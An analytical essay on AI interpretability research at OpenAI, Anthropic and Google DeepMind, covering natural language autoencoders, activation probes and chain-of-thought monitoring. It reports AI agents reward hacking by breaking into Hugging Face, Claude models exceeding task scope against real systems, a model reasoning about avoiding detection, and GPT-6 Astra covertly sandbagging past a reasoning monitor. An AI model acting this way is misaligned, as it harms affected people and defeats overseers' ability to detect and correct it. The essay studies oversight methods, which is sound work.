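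OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to find more efficient ways to train models to be interpretable. The other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second approach by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. If the translation is accurate, researchers can study the sparse model in place of the dense one. Their results with bridges were preliminary.

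OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet" and conceded that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. It pursued the project because written reasoning may stop being informative. OpenAI published this on 13 November 2025, less than three weeks before DeepMind's team explained why it had given up on full reverse engineering. During that short period, OpenAI's published aims were closer than DeepMind's to Anthropic's traditional aims. Anthropic was therefore not the only company trying to understand models completely, at least in 2025.

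### Who left, and what they worked on

The most significant departure since then is Dan Mossing's. He had worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically and was a senior author of the persona paper. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* described him as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability team. The sparse-circuits paper still listed him at OpenAI that November, but by June 2026, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, listed him as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. His MATS profile gives his main interest as "simple, practical interpretability approaches" for making models safer, which fits Anthropic's recent direction better than it fits OpenAI's ambitious bet.

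OpenAI had also lost Jeff Wu, the last-named author on the GPT-4 paper. In August 2024, *Fortune* listed him among safety researchers who had left. Gao, the first author on both that paper and the sparse-circuits paper, was still at OpenAI in November 2025. It is unclear who has led the team since Mossing left.

Many other departures from OpenAI's safety teams had little to do with interpretability. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* covered the move of Andrea Vallone, who had studied how models should respond to users in emotional distress. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) identifies none of them as an interpretability researcher. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators. The Superalignment team,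 however, did produce interpretability research, including the GPT-4 work on SAEs. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, a few weeks before the paper on that work appeared.

When researchers like these leave, a company loses people who know from experience which approaches fail, and a leader with the standing to ask for staff and computing power. OpenAI still has the methods, because its researchers published them and released the sparse models, the circuits and the code for viewing them. The persona and sparse-circuits papers show that the team recovered from the losses of 2024, but it is harder to tell whether it has recovered from losing Mossing.

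### Goodfire, and the case that neurons are already readable

The clearest recent sign of OpenAI's interest in interpretability is that it explored buying Goodfire, a startup with its own interpretability researchers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its staff scrambled to understand why. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, and OpenAI looked into buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic had already joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, the month of Amodei's essay.

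In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. This was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that can detect it in real time.

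The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman was also particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Part of Cammarata's evidence that neurons are already readable comes from InceptionV1, an early image model that had persuaded many researchers that they aren't. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. He blames ordinary design problems for overloading the later layers, and weak tools for making the neurons look even harder to interpret. When he retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

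For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of what he examined has one main job and another 7% has two related ones. In 2023 his project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks neurons often look confusing because they start by detecting one pattern and then extend to connected ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

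Cammarata's argument weakens one reason for OpenAI's sparse models, which is that neurons in dense models don't correspond to recognisable concepts. But besides knowing what each neuron responds to, researchers have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision, and the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues found was in the connections between nodes. Chris Potts may have had this partly in mind when, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), he objected that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier.

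### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. On 16 November 2026 the two companies settled on a smaller arrangement, in which Goodfire staff will work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other organisations whose staff will do the same, the AI safety groups Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

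*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give Goodfire a different role from the others. Its researchers will use their own platform to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. METR, by contrast, can set its own priorities within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months towards public reports, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

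OpenAI can remove confidential information before any of the four assessors publishes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

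These limits matter less for Goodfire than for the other three. An auditor who can't publish freely gives the public little assurance, but a contractor can still help OpenAI find out why a training run went wrong. That job depends mainly on access to the model's activations and training data. The agreement could therefore improve OpenAI's models a good deal while outsiders learn very little about them.

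The Goodfire talks are evidence that OpenAI was committed to interpretability but short of expertise in it. A company that wanted interpretability only for show would hardly explore paying $5 billion for it. But OpenAI never spent that money, and it sought help during a crisis, when the leader of its own team had joined a competitor or was about to. A company with a strong team might also hire outsiders for their tools or a second opinion, but the timing makes it more likely that OpenAI no longer had enough expertise of its own. Rebuilding its own team would be a firmer commitment, because Goodfire's researchers can leave when the agreement ends and take most of their experience with them.

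## Does interpretability change how each company tests and releases its models?

A finding about a model's internals can stay in a research paper, become evidence in the model's safety assessment, or change how the company trains, releases or safeguards the model. Anthropic has published the most about using interpretability in safety assessments. Public examples of findings that changed a company's decisions are rare, and the best-documented one comes from Google DeepMind.

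### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's researchers first needed to know whether an investigator could find a hidden fault. In the exercise that Amodei cited in his essay, they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, which grades answers automatically during training. This objective produced dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The auditors had to find the single objective behind these habits.

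Four teams took part, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would. The game is therefore good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but it doesn't separate the value of interpretability from the value of seeing the training data. Anthropic later acknowledged that its interpretability tools had worked by leading auditors back to that data. In a real case, the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

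### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that can work without the training data. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, compresses activations and rebuilds them, as an SAE does, but the intermediate step is a passage of English instead of a list of features. Anthropic starts with three copies of the same language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies an activation $h$. The verbalizer takes $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor sees only $z$ and has to produce the original activation from it:

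$$h \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\; z \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\; \hat{h}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

Anthropic trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to make $\hat{h}$ as similar to $h$ as possible, which doesn't require anyone to know the right explanation in advance. Squared distance is one simple way to measure the error.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) while Claude is partway through a couplet. The reconstructor produces (1, 4) from the explanation "a poem", a squared error of 4. It produces (2.8, 4.1) from "a poem whose next line will end in 'rabbit'", a squared error of 0.05. Training favours the more informative explanation. These numbers are invented, but in Anthropic's own demonstration, an NLA showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme on "rabbit".

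An explanation can have a low error and still be false. If the verbalizer invents a detail, such as the rabbit being in a garden, and the reconstructor has learned to ignore gardens, the error is still 0.05. The two models could also come to use a phrase as a private code that reconstructs the activation well but misleads a human reader. Anthropic gives the example of an NLA that wrongly described a text as containing phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can catch that mistake by checking the text. They have no such check for a claim about the model's motives, so they look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them by independent methods.

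*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how Anthropic then repeated the auditing game with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that had natural language autoencoders (NLAs) but not the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs were a large improvement, but agents using them still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model's motive was visible in dozens of strange habits. A motive that had little effect on a model's behaviour would presumably be harder to find.

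### What Anthropic found before releasing Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in the pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The main finding was that both models seemed to suspect they were being tested more often than they said. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA explanations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

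In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed such suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never stated it. They showed it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic use for training.

The low figure for real conversations shows that NLA outputs don't indicate suspicion everywhere. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude, and it might infer from the activations that a scenario is contrived and attribute that inference to the target model. The earlier steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps corroborate the finding by showing that awareness of a contrived scenario can affect what a model does.

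This counts as evidence in a safety assessment because it gives assessors a reason to discount some of a model's good behaviour, but it is only one part of a larger case. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment assessment. One limitation the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

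Evidence that interpretability changed a decision is thinner. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data that caused it. Anthropic presumably fixed the problem, so interpretability may have changed how it trained the model, though the fault was only a nuisance. Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and NLAs indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic doesn't say that it delayed a release over either finding. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei counts delaying Mythos among the company's costly decisions for safety, but Mowshowitz's summary doesn't connect the delay with interpretability. Even under the goal that Anthropic retired in October, interpretability only had to provide a useful signal in assessments, and its researchers would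 not have had a veto over releases.

### Investigating the break-ins of 2026

Interpretability had little to do with discovering the incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through transcripts. The company first scanned about 141,000 from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

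A version of the model that Anthropic examined with NLAs had already gained access to someone else's system, and the company learned of it about seven months later. This is only weak evidence against NLAs, because researchers had used them on other tests. But it shows that auditing a model's internals doesn't replace reading what the model did. Researchers could not have used NLAs for the search either, because NLAs produce hundreds of tokens per activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining a single layer's activations for one 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens.

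Interpretability is better suited to finding out why a model acted as it did. In the four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have mistakenly believed the instructions, or it may have suspected that the targets were real and carried on, which would be much more worrying. Its written reasoning alone can't show which happened, because Claude doesn't always write down its suspicions. Lindsey's team now investigates questions of this kind.

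A separate incident is harder to excuse as a mix-up, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults in the models, so Anthropic knew about them before the incidents came to light. A better diagnosis would not have helped unless the company had acted on it.

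### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's best-documented use of a model's internals is to detect dangerous users, rather than to check whether the model itself is dangerous. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative, checking every prompt with a second language model, can double the cost of running the service. Probes cost less because they reuse activations that Gemini already computes.

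Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A standard linear probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages them, so a short attack disappears in a long document. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected looks instead for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. In simplified form:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad s_{\text{window}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j$$

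Suppose a harmful request of 10 tokens sits in 100,000 tokens of harmless code. Each harmful token scores 6, each harmless one scores −2, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. The average is almost exactly −2, so the first probe misses the attack. The best window scores 6, so the second one catches it. (The real probe also gives some tokens within each window more weight than others.)

The error rates on test data show how much this helped, and where it didn't:

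| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised by an AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

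The selected probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on plain attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks spread over several turns or disguised by another AI. False alarms also matter, because nearly all users are harmless. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

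These findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in the versions of Gemini its customers use, so a method based on activations changed what the company shipped. Anthropic's researchers have developed similar probes, including one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tried to beat.

The Gemini probes don't test whether Gemini is deceptive. For that, Google used behavioural tests, which its technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes, of whether the model had enough stealth and awareness of its situation to carry out a deception. Nanda wants to use Anthropic's Jacobian lens in audits of Gemini, which suggests that DeepMind also wants to look inside the model for signs of deception. But there is stronger public evidence that Anthropic has done this before releasing a model.

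### OpenAI's reliance on written reasoning

OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to learn what its models intend. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues for this approach using the example of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A monitor that sees only actions can't tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't solve the problems or because it chose not to. The model's written reasoning might show which, and because it is in plain language, another model can read it on a large scale. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of the model that involves tools, both inside the company and among customers, and these monitors read the model's actions together with its reasoning.

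However, Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes none. The gap mostly closes when both models reason at length. In one test, a hint influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve far harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing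 any reasoning. It put Astra's "time horizon", a measure of problem difficulty, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol.

To test what this could mean for oversight, OpenAI told both models to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge (known as sandbagging) and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

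Several facts make this less alarming. OpenAI had instructed the models to hide their behaviour, and Astra broke fewer security and safety rules than Sol overall. The company also found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra had to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly during a coding task, a monitor with full access caught it every time. The danger is mainly in misbehaviour that needs little or no written reasoning, and the range of tasks that models can do that way is growing.

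Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's recurrent-depth design, which leaves part of the model's reasoning unwritten, alarmed safety experts. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. The system card lists activation monitoring as one alternative under investigation. When Astra was released in September, OpenAI was therefore still researching white-box monitoring, while its text monitoring could already alert staff to stop a task. Goodfire's researchers began working inside the company two months later.

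### What could replace a readable chain of thought

The basic argument for white-box monitoring is that a model can leave a step out of its written reasoning but still has to compute it, and the computation passes through its activations. This applies to every company whose models are learning to do more without writing it down, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is. It also applies to DeepMind's interpretability team, because one of the simple methods the team recommends trying first is reading what a model writes, which can miss unwritten steps.

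Probes and NLAs have complementary weaknesses. Probes use little enough compute to run on everything, but they depend on labelled examples. DeepMind could get these from security experts, whereas a company looking for sandbagging has to stage it, and a probe trained on staged sandbagging may miss the spontaneous kind. NLAs need no labels but use too much compute to run everywhere. A company could combine the two much as DeepMind combined probes with a language model, using probes to choose a few suspicious moments and NLAs to explain them. That would solve the compute problem but would not help with a deception that the probes failed to flag.

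### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

The best outside test of Anthropic's assessments came from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

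This seriously limits Anthropic's lead. METR based its agreement on what the models were unable to do, which Anthropic could have established without looking inside them. If Anthropic's interpretability work could show that a model had no dangerous motives, METR could have relied on that instead. Interpretability has added evidence to the company's assessments, but METR considered the alignment evidence as a whole, including interpretability, still too weak to support the conclusion.

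The review doesn't rule out that interpretability helped. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they couldn't test NLAs or any other tool themselves. They also assessed only Anthropic, and OpenAI and DeepMind might have done worse under the same scrutiny.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the group again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Limited capability will become less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic will then need much stronger evidence about their motives than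 it can get from an auditor who succeeds 15% of the time.
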